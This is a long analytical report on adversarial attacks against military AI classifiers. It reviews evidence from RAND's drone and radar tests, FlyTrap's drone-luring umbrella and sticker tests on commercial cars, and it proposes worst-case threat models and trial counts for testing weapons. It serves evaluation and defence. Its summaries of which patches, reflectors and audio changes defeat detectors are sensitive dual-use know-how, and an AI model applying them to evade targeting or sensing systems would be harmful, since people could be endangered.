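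Later work supports part of this account. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus*, also found that adversarially trained models rely more on low frequencies, and they attribute the models' robustness to this. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) cites Tsuzuku and Sato for the related finding that such models are sensitive to low-frequency noise.

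The frequency explanation suggests that norm-bounded training is a poor defense against paint. A distant camera loses most of a painted pattern's fine detail, and the coarse blocks that remain are closer to the frequencies where the training helps least. But frequency can't be the only reason for poor transfer, because the digital stickers on road signs kept all their fine detail. Those stickers could also change pixels by far more than the 16 brightness steps used in training, and they concentrated the change in a small area.

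Some protection probably carries over because adversarial training makes a model's scores change more slowly as the image changes, so a patch or a warp has to alter the image more to change the answer. This would explain why even training with a budget of 1/255 helped against very different attacks in the tests by Kang and colleagues.

### Larger and newer models

The 2019 experiments used convolutional networks, mostly small by current standards, and none involved object detectors or overhead images. More recent tests suggest that a model's design and training data can also affect its resistance to patches. *Vision Transformers* (2025) tried patches designed for convolutional networks on several transformers, with success rates from 40% to over 99%, and attributes the lower rate to training on larger and more varied image collections. In *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), ready-made patches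 cut the accuracy of one convolutional network from 76.1% to 29.8% and of another from 78.3% to 46.5%. Transformers were more resistant when patches and noise appeared together.

More data also helped slightly in the tests by Kang and colleagues. A network trained on about a billion images averaged 19.0 against the six unfamiliar attacks, compared with 13.4 for the same design with ordinary training. These comparisons don't show whether adversarial training would still help a large pretrained model.

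*IPG* (2025) reports that training detectors on adversarial patches greatly improved their results against those same patches. An enemy would presumably use different patches, so a military test should include some that were held back from training.

### Where to spend training effort

Varied, random changes to the training images are a good place to start because they can improve robustness without lowering clean accuracy. Yin and colleagues tested AutoAugment, which applies a mixture of image changes originally chosen to improve clean accuracy. It raised accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 96.3% to 96.9%. Accuracy in fog rose from 90.0% to 94.6%, even though the team had removed AutoAugment's brightness and contrast changes. Average accuracy across 15 kinds of image damage was 86.1%, compared with 81.0% for adversarial training. A similar method, AugMix, raised a network's average score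 against the unfamiliar attacks in the Kang tests from 13.2 to 23.2, also without reducing clean accuracy.

The choice of training method also depends on how often the program expects each attack. On the road-sign images used for the patch test, occlusion training lowered accuracy without a patch from 98.4% to 94.7% but raised it from 58.6% to 89.3% when a patch covered 10% of the image. By Goodfellow's rule, occlusion training is worthwhile if more than about 11% of images contain such a patch. Below that share, the ordinary model has the best overall accuracy, and above it the occlusion-trained model does, so the adversarially trained model is never the best of the three.

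A vehicle program would need to repeat this calculation with its own images and likely attacks. If nets and unusual viewing angles are the main concern, it should focus mostly on images of those conditions. Adversarial training with a small budget might still be worth adding, since it lowered clean accuracy by only half a percentage point in Kang and colleagues' tests. Training with a large budget makes sense mainly when an intruder could alter the digital image. In the road-sign test at 8/255, large-budget training gave 86.8% accuracy, compared with 46.9% for occlusion training.

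## Optimized patterns against simple deception in realistic tests

RAND's study is the main public attempt to compare optimized attacks with simple deception in a military setting. Zhang and colleagues finished the research in August 2021 for the Office of the US Secretary of Defense, so their models and attacks are old by current standards. In the summary RAND published in December 2022, they conclude that attacks designed to hide objects from AI are a smaller risk to the US military than academic papers imply, because such attacks are hard to carry out and cheaper methods often work better. Their drone flights support the first reason fairly well, but most of their evidence for the second comes from voice recordings.

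### The hidden asset

In RAND's scenario, an army, Blue, is looking for a valuable object belonging to its enemy, Red. Blue collects far more aerial photographs, radar images and intercepted radio messages than people can examine. AI models search all three, another program combines their results, and people check whatever the models report. Red succeeds if the models overlook the object. Red could also use decoys to swamp Blue with false reports, but Zhang and colleagues left that for later work.

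They assume that Red must change the object or its signals, because an intruder inside Blue's network would have more destructive options than altering pixels. They also assume, in Blue's favor, that at least one of Blue's sensors picks up the object.

### What secrecy is worth

The first experiment measured how much Red gains from knowing Blue's model. Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier on CIFAR-10 to 73% accuracy and attacked it with the fast gradient sign method, a one-step version of PGD. When Red didn't have Blue's model, it trained a substitute and used it to compute the attack.

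| What Red knows | Blue's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 8% |
| Its training images and design | 10% |
| Its design only | 15% |
| Its training images only | 16% |
| None of these | 18% |

A fully informed Red reduced Blue's accuracy by 65 percentage points. With complete secrecy, the reduction was still 55 points. When Zhang and colleagues also blurred Red's training images to imitate a different camera, Blue's accuracy was 20%, compared with 10% for guessing.

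The experiment probably understates the value of secrecy. Zhang and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 images are so alike that Red's substitute may have closely matched Blue's model. Red could also change every pixel of the digital image, so the figures don't apply to paint or patches.

Blue's defences could lower its own accuracy. One defence was to keep spare models in case Red stole the one in use, which meant dividing the training images among them. Three models, each trained on a third of the images, were 10% to 12% accurate against an uninformed Red, compared with 18% for one model trained on all of them. Shuffling the pixels before classification made the attacks much less effective but cut Blue's ordinary accuracy by 20%.

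### Patches on a Jeep

For the flights, the team fixed printed patches to a Jeep Wrangler and laid others on the ground along its route through dense foliage and open desert. A photographer filmed the Jeep from a drone at heights of up to 400 ft. Red knew all three target object detectors, which shared a 2015 design but were trained on different images. In software, the patches cut detection rates almost to zero.

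Outdoors, the patches still confused the detectors at about 100 ft but stopped working above that height, where the camera could no longer resolve the patterns. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with single frames and give no success rates for the flights. In the frames from 100 ft, the patches made the detectors report the Jeep as two objects, which hardly hides it, since an operator searching for vehicles would probably still look there.

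The detectors were also poor substitutes for a military system. None had a class for Jeeps, and two were trained on overhead images of towns and cities. One often labelled the Jeep a building.

Zhang and colleagues infer that Red would need patches at least the size of football fields against distant aircraft, and so couldn't protect a moving vehicle. This seems too strong, because the patch size Red needs depends on the number of pixels per vehicle, which height alone doesn't determine. A distant surveillance aircraft can carry a longer lens, and its detector needs a certain number of pixels on a vehicle to recognise it. A patch on the roof takes up a share of those pixels at any distance. The camera would lose the patch's fine detail, but in software, ground strips that Woo and Lee had smoothed almost to a single colour still cut a detector's confidence by nearly half.

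### Other tests from the air

Some patches work beyond the 100 ft limit. The roof patches that Du and colleagues filmed still worked from 40 m (about 130 ft), although the team had computed them from photographs of the site.

In simulation, Shrestha and colleagues found that a roof decal's success rate fell steeply at roughly the height where RAND's patches failed. They designed the decal with full knowledge of the target model, which labels every pixel of an aerial image. Seen from almost directly above, the decal succeeded 69.1% of the time at 19 to 30 m, 18.2% at 30 to 40 m and 3.6% at 50 to 63 m. Across all heights, success fell from 28.9% when the camera was within 10 degrees of vertical to zero beyond 60 degrees. Against object detectors, the decal did little better than any other sheet of the same size.

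Shrestha and colleagues compared a single decal for every vehicle and view with a separate printable decal for each image. On 24 images, the single decal succeeded 41.7% of the time, while the image-specific decals always succeeded. In the physical test with die-cast cars, the only success came at the closest distance, which was below the range of heights in the simulation.

The 2022 paper *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* also concluded that patches are much harder to use against overhead detectors than in the settings researchers had tried before. But RAND's Gavin Hartnett worked on both studies, so this is weak independent confirmation.

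The best counterexample, *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025), comes from much closer range and attacks drones that follow a person automatically. Such a drone keeps its distance by keeping the box around its target the same size in the camera image. When the attacker opens an umbrella with a computed pattern, the tracking model locks onto a small part of the pattern, and the drone moves closer because its target seems to have shrunk.

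Xie and colleagues tried this on three commercial drones whose software they didn't know, with ten flights each. In 60% of its flights, a DJI Mini 4 Pro that started 12 m away came within 9 m, close enough for a net gun. Two lighter drones, which normally follow at about 2 m, crashed in 60% and 80% of flights. A plain black umbrella had no effect in ten tests, so the pattern mattered.

However, only one of the printed umbrellas fooled all three drones, and its pattern looks like a small standing person. A hand-drawn figure might work too, in which case the umbrella is closer to a decoy than to an optimized attack. The umbrella worked well at up to 20 m and might work at 30 or 40 m, so it doesn't contradict RAND's result for greater heights. But it shows that an optimized pattern can bring down a drone that flies close to its target, as many small attack drones do.

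### One detection every 3.3 seconds

RAND's argument against patches rests on tracking as well as height. Zhang and colleagues calculate that even if a patch worked 99% of the time, Blue would correctly identify the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds, often enough for software to track it. At 30 frames a second, a detector that succeeds in 1% of frames averages one detection every 100 frames, or 3.3 seconds.

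According to a note in the report, this assumes uncorrelated errors, meaning that a failure in one frame doesn't make failure in the next more likely. That assumption is implausible for video. A drone flying at 20 metres per second moves only 67 cm between frames. If it passes a vehicle 60 m away, its viewing angle changes by about 0.6 degrees per frame, so a patch that works in one frame will usually work in the next.

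The chance that Blue never detects the vehicle during a 10-second pass of 300 frames depends heavily on whether the frames are independent. If they all are, the chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If the patch either works for the whole pass or fails for the whole pass, the chance is 99%. The table adds two cases in between, in which the patch works or fails for short blocks of frames.

| Frames that succeed or fail together | Independent chances in 10 seconds | Chance of no detection |
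|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 5% |
| 10 (a third of a second) | 30 | 74% |
| 30 (one second) | 10 | 90% |
| 300 (the whole pass) | 1 | 99% |

In every row of the table, Blue detects the vehicle in 1% of frames on average, but in lower rows the detections come in longer and rarer runs. A moving drone probably falls somewhere in the middle, because sensor noise and compression change from frame to frame, while the view takes a few seconds to change substantially.

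Independent errors also make it harder for Blue to track the vehicle. Detectors raise false alarms, so tracking software often ignores an object until it has appeared in several frames. If the software needs three detections in a row and each frame has an independent 1% chance, Blue has about a 0.03% chance of getting them during the pass. With one-second blocks, Blue has a 10% chance of detecting the vehicle, but each success gives it 30 detections in a row. RAND's figure of 3.3 seconds therefore doesn't show that Blue could follow the vehicle.

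Correlation matters much less for a patch that fails more often. With one-second blocks, a patch that works 80% of the time has only a 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, chance of staying effective through a 10-second pass. The roof decal, which worked 69.1% of the time in simulation from 19 to 30 m, would have a 2.5% chance. No aerial test showed a patch working 99% of the time outdoors, so Zhang and colleagues are probably right that a drone with time to look would find the vehicle, even though their calculation doesn't prove it.

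### Commercial cars that remember a sign

Tests on cars show how much a system's design can matter once it sees an object repeatedly. In 2019, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* reported that computed signs had consistently fooled one commercial car in real driving. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether such attacks work more widely. They drove four recent car models from leading brands towards stop signs and speed limit signs with stickers meant to keep the cars from detecting them. They had no access to the cars' software, so they rebuilt three published attacks and computed the stickers on two publicly available detectors.

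Of 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and public detector, 28 had no effect. The other two, both against the stop-sign function of the same car, worked in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% that the original papers reported when attacks were transferred from one academic model to another.

Three runs per combination is very few, since an attack that works half the time would fail all three runs one time in eight. The tests also took place in bright sun at 5 mph. Even so, the results suggest that secrecy protects real products far more than RAND's CIFAR-10 experiment implied.

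Wang and colleagues found that memory partly explains the cars' resistance to attack. They showed each parked car a sign for as little as one second, hid it for up to a minute, then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory. To hide a sign from one of these cars, an attacker has to prevent the car from detecting it throughout the approach. Memory can't be the full explanation, because the fourth car showed no such memory and still withstood every attack.

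The published attacks worked better at some points in the approach than at others. The table gives the share of video frames in which each attack hid a stop sign from a detector the attacker knew fully. The attack names are those used by Wang and colleagues.

| Distance to sign | RP2 | SIB | FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% | 74.5% |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% | 100% | 47.8% |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% | 99.2% | 3.1% |
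| 10–15 m | 23.8% | 82.0% | 13.6% |
| 5–10 m | 10.0% | 56.6% | 57.1% |
| 0–5 m | 41.8% | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| Average | 56.8% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| Estimated success for the whole approach | 6.6% | 45.1% | 5.2% |

To get the last row, Wang and colleagues multiply the success rates together. If the car can detect the sign over a distance d, travels at speed v and needs a time t to memorize the sign, it gets d/(vt) chances. For n equal distance ranges with success rates f₁ to fₙ, the attack hides the sign throughout with probability

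(f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ)^(d/(nvt)).

At 15 metres per second, a car that needs half a second to memorize a sign gets four chances over 30 m. For RP2, the formula then gives 3.5%. The 6.6% in the table is an average over several speeds and memorizing times.

In these figures, the failures cluster at particular distances, which contradicts the assumption of uncorrelated errors. But the figures support RAND's conclusion for a weapon that closes in on its target, such as a diving drone, because it passes through the distances where the pattern fails. A drone that circles at one height may stay at a distance where the pattern works.

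Memory has the opposite effect on false positives, so RAND's reassuring result about hiding doesn't extend to them. An attacker who wants a car to detect a nonexistent sign needs to succeed only once. Against unfamiliar detectors, one published method had an estimated 12.4% chance of hiding a stop sign throughout the approach and a 64.2% chance of making a false one register. A weapon that locks onto the first confident report would have the same weakness. If its classifier has a 1% chance of mistaking a particular bus for a troop carrier at each of ten independent looks, the chance of at least one mistake is almost 10%.

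### Radar reflectors

Zhang and colleagues also examined synthetic aperture radar, which combines echoes collected along an aircraft's path into a detailed image. Their attack used corner reflectors, cheap metal shapes that send radar waves straight back and appear as bright spots. A reflector a foot wide can produce an echo strong enough to obscure objects beside it.

The experiment used reflectors simulated in software. The detector had learned to find and identify ten types of military vehicle from real radar images of vehicles pasted onto larger scenes. Its mean average precision was 57% without reflectors and 32% with one in the centre of each vehicle. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect. After retraining on vehicles with reflectors, the detector scored 56%.

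Putting a reflector on a tank is a simple deception because Red needs no knowledge of the model to do it. Reflectors worked well until Blue retrained its detector. But the retrained detector was tested on reflectors in the same central position as in its training data, and Red could move them or use larger ones. Zhang and colleagues expect that large enough reflectors could obscure a whole scene, though these would be hard to move.

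They still consider reflectors a poor way to hide, because bright spots attract attention and Blue could send a camera to check them. This argument is weaker if Red also puts reflectors in hundreds of empty places. A jammer that adds false objects to the radar picture could fool people as well as models, so Red would have little reason to compute a pattern that fools only the AI.

### Slowed speech and static

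Only the study's voice experiment directly compares an optimized attack with simple alternatives. Zhang and colleagues tested a speaker-identification model on recordings of 100 people speaking Mandarin. The optimized attack, developed by Carlini and Wagner, adds faint noise to make transcription software write down the wrong words. In a demonstration, the software transcribed a recording of "we plan on retreating" as "continue forward", although listeners heard no difference.

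| Change to the recording | Speakers correctly identified |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

Slowing the audio by cutting its sampling rate by as little as 10% was simple, hard to hear and far more damaging than the optimized attack. The comparison isn't fair, however, because Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on speaker identification. Carlini and Wagner designed it to fool transcription models, and against one it could succeed every time. An attack computed for speaker identification would probably have done better.

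The simple methods have weaknesses too. Blue could train its model on several sampling rates. A basic statistical analysis also separated slowed, quiet and static-filled recordings from the originals, but it was much less effective at detecting the optimized ones.

Zhang and colleagues also sent altered and unaltered recordings over a real radio link. Both arrived too noisy for automatic transcription, so the test provides little evidence about the attack. They mention FAKEBOB, a newer attack that works without access to the model and succeeded 70% to 100% of the time when played through the air, though usually in quiet laboratories.

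These results show that simple changes to a signal can badly degrade a model's performance, but not that a net hides a tank better than a computed pattern does. The Jeep flights included no net or tarpaulin for comparison. RAND's claim that simple methods often work better is plausible for vehicles, since a tarpaulin works at any height, but the study doesn't test it.

### Combining the sensors

A printed patch doesn't affect radar or radio interception, so Zhang and colleagues recommend combining sensors. How much this helps depends on the rule for combining them. Suppose the camera misses a vehicle 10% of the time, radar 20% and radio interception 50%, all independently, and a patch raises the camera's miss rate to 90%.

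| Rule for reporting a vehicle | Missed without a patch | Missed with a patch | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one sensor detects it | 1% | 9% | 14% |
| At least two sensors detect it | 15% | 55% | 0.7% |

The last column assumes that each sensor raises a false alarm 5% of the time. Blue in RAND's scenario could use the first rule, because people check every report. A weapon that fires without a human check would need a rule closer to the second, and the patch would then be far more useful to Red. Many munitions have only one sensor, so they can't combine readings.

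The study's evidence on combined sensors comes from an accident in March 2018, not an experiment. An Uber test car with a camera, radar and a laser scanner killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. In the last 5.6 seconds before the impact, the car's software changed its classification of her at least six times. Each time it discarded the record of her movement, so it couldn't predict that she would cross the car's path. Zhang and colleagues point out that a majority vote would also have failed, because two of the three sensors didn't recognise her. They recommend software that keeps following an object even when its label changes.

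Simple deception can also defeat several sensors at once. A launcher parked in a metal shed with its radios off is invisible to the camera, is hard for radar to identify and emits no radio signals. Zhang and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that at least one sensor picks up the object.

### Comiter's warning

In *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 Belfer Center report, Comiter is much more pessimistic than RAND. He lists the military among the five areas that attacks on AI affect most immediately. He argues that the weaknesses come from the way models learn, so programmers can't fix them like ordinary bugs. An enemy can invent endless variations that a limited training set doesn't include. In his opening scenario, a terrorist uses a few pieces of tape to make self-driving cars mistake a stop sign for a green light.

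The tests on commercial cars suggest that this is much harder than Comiter implies, since most of the computed stickers had no effect. But the two combinations that worked in every run support part of his argument, that a popular product can have a serious weakness an attacker can exploit without access to its software.

Comiter's main military example is the inflatable tanks that the Allies displayed in England before D-Day to make Germany expect a landing at Calais. He compares the German analysts who studied the photographs to a pattern-matching model. But the tanks fooled people, and nobody used a model to compute their appearance. The example is a good reason to worry about decoys, which RAND's study leaves out, but not about optimized patterns.

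Comiter also covers attacks that corrupt a model's training data, so part of the disagreement is about scope. RAND's judgment is better supported on whether a crew can hide a vehicle from a drone with a computed pattern, because it draws on flights. Those flights used one vehicle and detectors that were already several years old, so they can't show how a current military model would perform. Red-team work such as DARPA's could test that directly.

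Both reports recommend that governments prepare for attacks that succeed. Zhang and colleagues think retraining a model against a known attack is often trivial, and estimate that software updates take hours. Schuyler Moore's example of a model that needs six months of retraining suggests that this is optimistic. Zhang and colleagues don't estimate how long Blue would take to notice the attack, because that depends on luck and on how often people check images in which the model found nothing.

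## Choosing the threat models that define a weapon's worst-case reliability

A buyer has to turn these findings into a test that a weapon can pass or fail. The main US rule on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires enough testing to give "sufficient confidence" that weapons will work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures".

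The word "practicable" excludes most of what PGD can do to an image, but which physical countermeasures are practicable depends on the enemy. Almost any army can use nets, while repainting every vehicle to defeat one model of drone might be practicable only for a rich country in a long war. A useful definition of worst-case reliability therefore has to include what each countermeasure costs the enemy.

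### Worst-case error as a curve

For any budget B, the worst-case error is the highest error rate an enemy can cause with physical actions that cost no more than B. The error rate is an average over the views and weather that the enemy doesn't control:

W(B) = max of Σᵥ p(v)·e(a, v), over all actions a with c(a) ≤ B.

- a is a complete course of action, such as a paint scheme, a net, a layout of decoys or several of these together. Doing nothing also counts as an action.
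- c(a) is what the action costs the enemy. The actions that cost B or less make up the action set.
- v is one combination of conditions outside the enemy's control, such as the drone's direction, the haze and the sensor noise. Its probability is p(v).
- e(a, v) is the error rate when the enemy has taken action a and the conditions are v.

The formula averages over the conditions before it takes the maximum, because a crew must commit to its paint or net before it knows the view. Anything the enemy can choose belongs in *a*. If a convoy moves only in fog, for example, the fog is part of *a*, and the convoy loses time waiting for it.

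The table shows invented figures for one classifier, with costs in crew-hours per vehicle.

| Action | Cost | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 8% |
| Branches | 2 | 20% |
| Net | 5 | 35% |
| Printed sheets with a computed pattern | 12 | 30% |
| Net and heat screen | 20 | 50% |

If the enemy has no time for an attack, the worst-case error is 8%, the random-sample error in the expected conditions. It rises to 20% at 2 hours, 35% at 5 hours and 50% at 20 hours. The printed sheets don't affect the curve, because an enemy with 12 hours would do better with a net. They would matter only if they caused more errors or took less time.

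Which of two classifiers has the lower worst-case error can depend on how much time the attacker has. Suppose classifier A errs 10% of the time against attacks that take less than 5 hours and 60% of the time against the best attacks that take longer, while classifier B errs 25% of the time however long the attacker spends. A is better against a militia that spends an hour or two on each vehicle, but B is better against an army with time to prepare. A buyer who wants a single error rate therefore has to specify the attacker's time budget.

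Missed targets and false reports need separate curves against attacker budget. An enemy has a clear reason to spend money on hiding tanks, but when a classifier mislabels a bus as a troop carrier, there is often no attacker. For false reports, the value at a budget of zero may therefore matter more than the rest of the curve.

### What counts as a cost

Nets and heat screens cost money, but a net also takes time to put up and slows the vehicle down, and a heat screen adds weight. Combining these into one number requires judgments that officers will dispute. A tester can reduce the dispute by setting several limits at once, for example 10 crew-hours, 50 kg and a turret that can still turn.

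The cost per vehicle of a computed pattern also depends on how many vehicles will carry it. If developing one costs $2 million, an army with 5,000 vehicles pays $400 per vehicle, while a force with 50 pays $40,000. The same attack can therefore be practical for one enemy and not for another.

The average in the formula can hide a high error rate in one condition, such as the low sun on wet sand in the first example. A low average error does little to protect people who live where that condition is common. A buyer can set an error limit for each condition as well as for the average, though this makes testing much more expensive.

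### Five candidate threat models

| Threat model | Realism | Coverage | Cost to test | Ability to rank models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm-bounded perturbations | Low, unless the enemy can alter the image file | Tiny pixel changes, but not nets or bold paint | Computer time | Poor for ordinary models |
| Known camouflage and decoys | High | Only the methods on the list | Vehicles, materials and flights | Good for the listed methods |
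| Physical attacks optimized on a substitute | Moderate to high for an enemy with engineers | New patterns, if they transfer | Field trials and computer time | Depends on the substitute |
| White-box physical attacks | High once the enemy has captured the weapon | New patterns aimed at this model | Field trials and specialists | Good if each model faces the same effort |
| Digital injection | Depends on the security of the data link | Any change to the image | Low for the classifier, high for the whole weapon | Poor, since a replaced image fools every model |

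The one advantage of norm-bounded tests as an acceptance criterion is that their rules are exact. Anyone with the model and the images can repeat the test, and nobody can dispute the right label. That could justify a pass mark for software that analyses image files from unknown senders. For a camera on a weapon, norm-bounded attacks work better as a diagnostic. If the model's score against them drops sharply after a software update while clean accuracy stays the same, something in the model has changed and an engineer should find out what. Making the score a contract target is risky because, as the transfer experiments showed, training for a higher score can make a model worse against other attacks.

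Performance against camouflage and decoys that the enemy already uses is the strongest acceptance criterion. A manufacturer can't call such a test unrealistic, and a weapon that fails it isn't ready. Error rates on the test also tend to fall between the extremes of 0% and 100%, so they can be used to tell good models from bad ones.

Attacks optimized on a substitute model represent an enemy that has engineers but hasn't captured the weapon. They are a reasonable acceptance criterion for a new weapon whose software is still secret, but they can rank weapons misleadingly. If weapon X has the same network design as the substitute and weapon Y has a different one, Y may do better only because the attack transfers badly to it. A real enemy might pick a substitute closer to Y. The tester should use several substitutes and report the highest error rate for each weapon. Results can vary widely, since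 most of the computed stickers failed against commercial cars while one printed umbrella fooled three different drones.

White-box physical attacks become realistic when an army loses many copies of a weapon. Suppose each lost drone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving the enemy a readable copy of the model. After 2,000 losses, the chance that the enemy has at least one copy is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. A buyer of cheap attack drones should therefore include white-box attacks in the acceptance test. For a missile that usually destroys itself, white-box attacks are more useful as a diagnostic of how much the weapon depends on keeping the model secret.

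In principle, the worst white-box attack is at least as damaging as the worst attack computed on a substitute model, because an enemy with the real model can still use a substitute. Measured results don't always match this. The vehicle textures that Liu and colleagues computed did slightly better against detectors they hadn't used to compute them. A tester should run both kinds of attack and keep the more damaging result.

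Digital injection isn't much use as a criterion or a diagnostic for the classifier alone. An intruder who can replace the whole image can show the classifier a tank when the camera is pointing at a bus, and no classifier can detect the substitution from the image. Security engineers can test the data link and the computer directly. The exception is an intruder who has to keep the changes small, and norm-bounded tests already cover that case.

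The acceptance test for the weapon as a whole should include injection. Nathaniel Bastian, who manages a test program at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, complained in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that work on these risks has been "overly focused on the model". He lists sensors, data links and development systems among the other places an enemy could attack. His criticism is fair, but testers should still report break-ins separately, because a failure caused by someone getting into the data link needs a different repair from one caused by a net.

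### Methods missing from the list

The obvious objection to testing against known tactics is that an enemy will invent new ones. Let k be the share of encounters in which the enemy uses a method on the test list. The error rate in the field is then

k × (error on listed methods) + (1 − k) × (error on new methods).

If k, the share of attacks that use listed methods, is 80%, and the weapon errs 5% of the time against listed methods and 40% against new ones, the overall error rate is 12%. Once the enemy notices that the listed methods rarely work, it will use them less, so passing a test based on those methods can make the test less representative of actual attacks. If k falls to 20%, the overall error rate rises to 33%, though the weapon hasn't changed.

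Manufacturers can also train for the list. A buyer can guard against this by keeping some of the methods secret until the test.

A leave-one-out test gives a rough estimate of the model's error on new kinds of cover. If the list has six kinds, the manufacturer trains six versions of the model, each without photographs of a different kind, and tests each version on the kind it hasn't seen. The estimated error will probably be too low, because a new kind of cover may differ from the listed ones more than they differ from each other. For example, a list of nets, branches and tarpaulins would have done little to prepare a manufacturer for tyres on a bomber's wings.

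A red team, a group that plays the enemy in a test, can look for attack methods nobody has listed. The buyer gives soldiers and engineers a vehicle, a fixed budget and perhaps a week to defeat the weapon by any physical means. The red team's low-cost methods then go on the same curve as its computed patterns. The result depends on the team's skill and effort, which is a serious drawback when different teams test different weapons.

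### How many trials a claim needs

If a weapon's true error rate is p under one enemy action in one condition, the chance that it gets n independent trials right is (1 − p)ⁿ. At an error rate of 5%, the chance of 58 correct results in a row is 5.1%, and the chance of 59 is 4.8%. A tester who sees 59 trials without a failure can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. Showing that it is below 1% at the same confidence takes 299 failure-free trials.

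These trials have to be independent. Neighbouring video frames tend to succeed or fail together, so the tester should count a whole pass as one trial. If all 59 passes use one truck in one field, the result applies only to that truck in that field.

Making the same claim for each of twenty conditions takes 20 × 59 = 1,180 trials. But a good weapon will almost certainly fail this test. If its true error rate is 0.5% in every condition, a tenth of the limit, it gets through one condition without a failure 74% of the time and through all twenty with probability

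0.995¹¹⁸⁰ ≈ 0.3%.

Allowing a few failures in each condition fixes the problem, but it takes more trials to keep the same confidence. The table shows how many.

| Failures allowed per condition | Trials per condition | Trials for 20 conditions | Chance that a weapon with 0.5% error passes all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 1,180 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 93 | 1,860 | 19% |
| 2 | 124 | 2,480 | 61% |
| 3 | 153 | 3,060 | 86% |

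Under every rule in the table, a weapon whose true error rate is 5% or more in even one condition has at most a 5% chance of passing, so the buyer doesn't need a stricter limit just because there are twenty conditions. But a manufacturer who can submit the same bad weapon ten times may have up to a 40% chance of getting it through, so the buyer should count earlier failures.

The number of trials also scales with the number of enemy actions. Testing the 18 combinations of cover and density suggested earlier in all twenty conditions takes 18 × 20 × 59 = 21,240 trials. Drawing the conditions at random for each combination takes only 18 × 59 = 1,062, because this tests the average error rate over conditions, which is what the worst-case curve uses. A classifier could pass this smaller test with an error rate of 80% in one of the twenty conditions, so a buyer who is worried about a particular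 condition should test it separately.

Testers can run fewer field trials by using simulation to pick the most promising attacks. This screening can also discard an attack that works outdoors because of something the simulator leaves out, so some field trials should test attacks that did badly in simulation.

### Retesting the worst attack found

Luck can greatly inflate the highest of many measured error rates. If 18 covers each cause errors 20% of the time, and a tester tries each one 50 times, the highest measured rate will typically be around 30%.

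Fresh trials remove this bias because luck in the old trials does not affect their results. They should use new places and new flights, since a pattern that engineers adjusted to one car park may have succeeded partly because of conditions there.

Even after retesting, the tester may underestimate the worst case, because a more damaging attack may exist that nobody tried. Suppose the chosen cover causes 24 errors in 100 fresh trials. The tester can say with 95% confidence that this cover's true error rate is at least about 17%. The enemy can use the cover too, so the weapon's worst-case error rate is at least that high, but the trials don't put an upper limit on it. When Engstrom and colleagues tested classifiers on rotated photographs, a gradient search found far fewer errors than trying every angle and shift on a grid.

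Setting an upper limit on the true worst case requires a complete search of the action set or a proof. A complete search is possible for a short list of covers or a coarse grid of headings and positions, but not for every paint scheme. Proofs exist for some narrowly defined attacks, including small pixel changes, patches of limited size and image rotations, but they don't cover everything a crew can do with paint, nets and decoys.

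A bad result is therefore strong evidence against a weapon, but the value of a good result depends on how thoroughly testers searched for attacks. An acceptance report should list how many people looked for attacks, how long they had, what they knew about the model and how many times they could test it. Without those details, readers can't distinguish 5% after a week of skilled effort from 5% after an afternoon with one net.

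### What the US directive requires

Directive 3000.09 supports a physical threat model more clearly than a norm-bounded one. It addresses practicable countermeasures and also requires the armed services to use AI that is resilient "in real-world settings and against adversarial attacks and spoofing". It doesn't specify an error rate for this resilience. Instead, a Department of Defense under secretary oversees the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", and another office evaluates whether the tests were realistic and included possible enemy action.

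The term "adversarial attacks" could include norm-bounded perturbations if an intruder can gain access to the image. A program office that reported only robust accuracy would struggle to show that it had tested realistic countermeasures.

The directive also deals with new enemy tactics. Senior officials must approve autonomous weapons, except those in a few exempt categories, before development and again before fielding. A modified version needs new approval if the expected countermeasures differ substantially from those that officials considered before. That rule doesn't clearly apply if the enemy changes its tactics and the weapon stays the same. Even then, the armed services have to watch for changes in the operational environment that call for more testing.

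The directive's testing rules cover both autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that a person has selected, but the directive excludes unarmed platforms. A reconnaissance drone may therefore fall outside it, even if the drone's classifier labels a bus as a troop carrier and an artillery unit that receives the label fires on the bus. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* considers what would have to change if the Pentagon treated such a chain, from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system.

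These rules may soon change. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. No new version appears to have been published by late October, so the 2023 text is probably still in force. Yearly reviews would help with new camouflage only if they also led to new tests.

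### Practice and other official guidance

Some Pentagon projects may not be following the guidance closely. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for the US Congress, surveyed officials from ten AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Without monitoring, an army may not notice that the enemy has found a new cover that fools the classifier.

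The survey covered ten of more than 300 projects, some of them at an early stage, and KJZZ doesn't say whether any of the risks involved deception by an enemy. Finding a risk can also mean that a team is testing properly. The staffing figures are a clearer sign of a problem. The Pentagon's Responsible AI division had authority to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three posts by February 2026.

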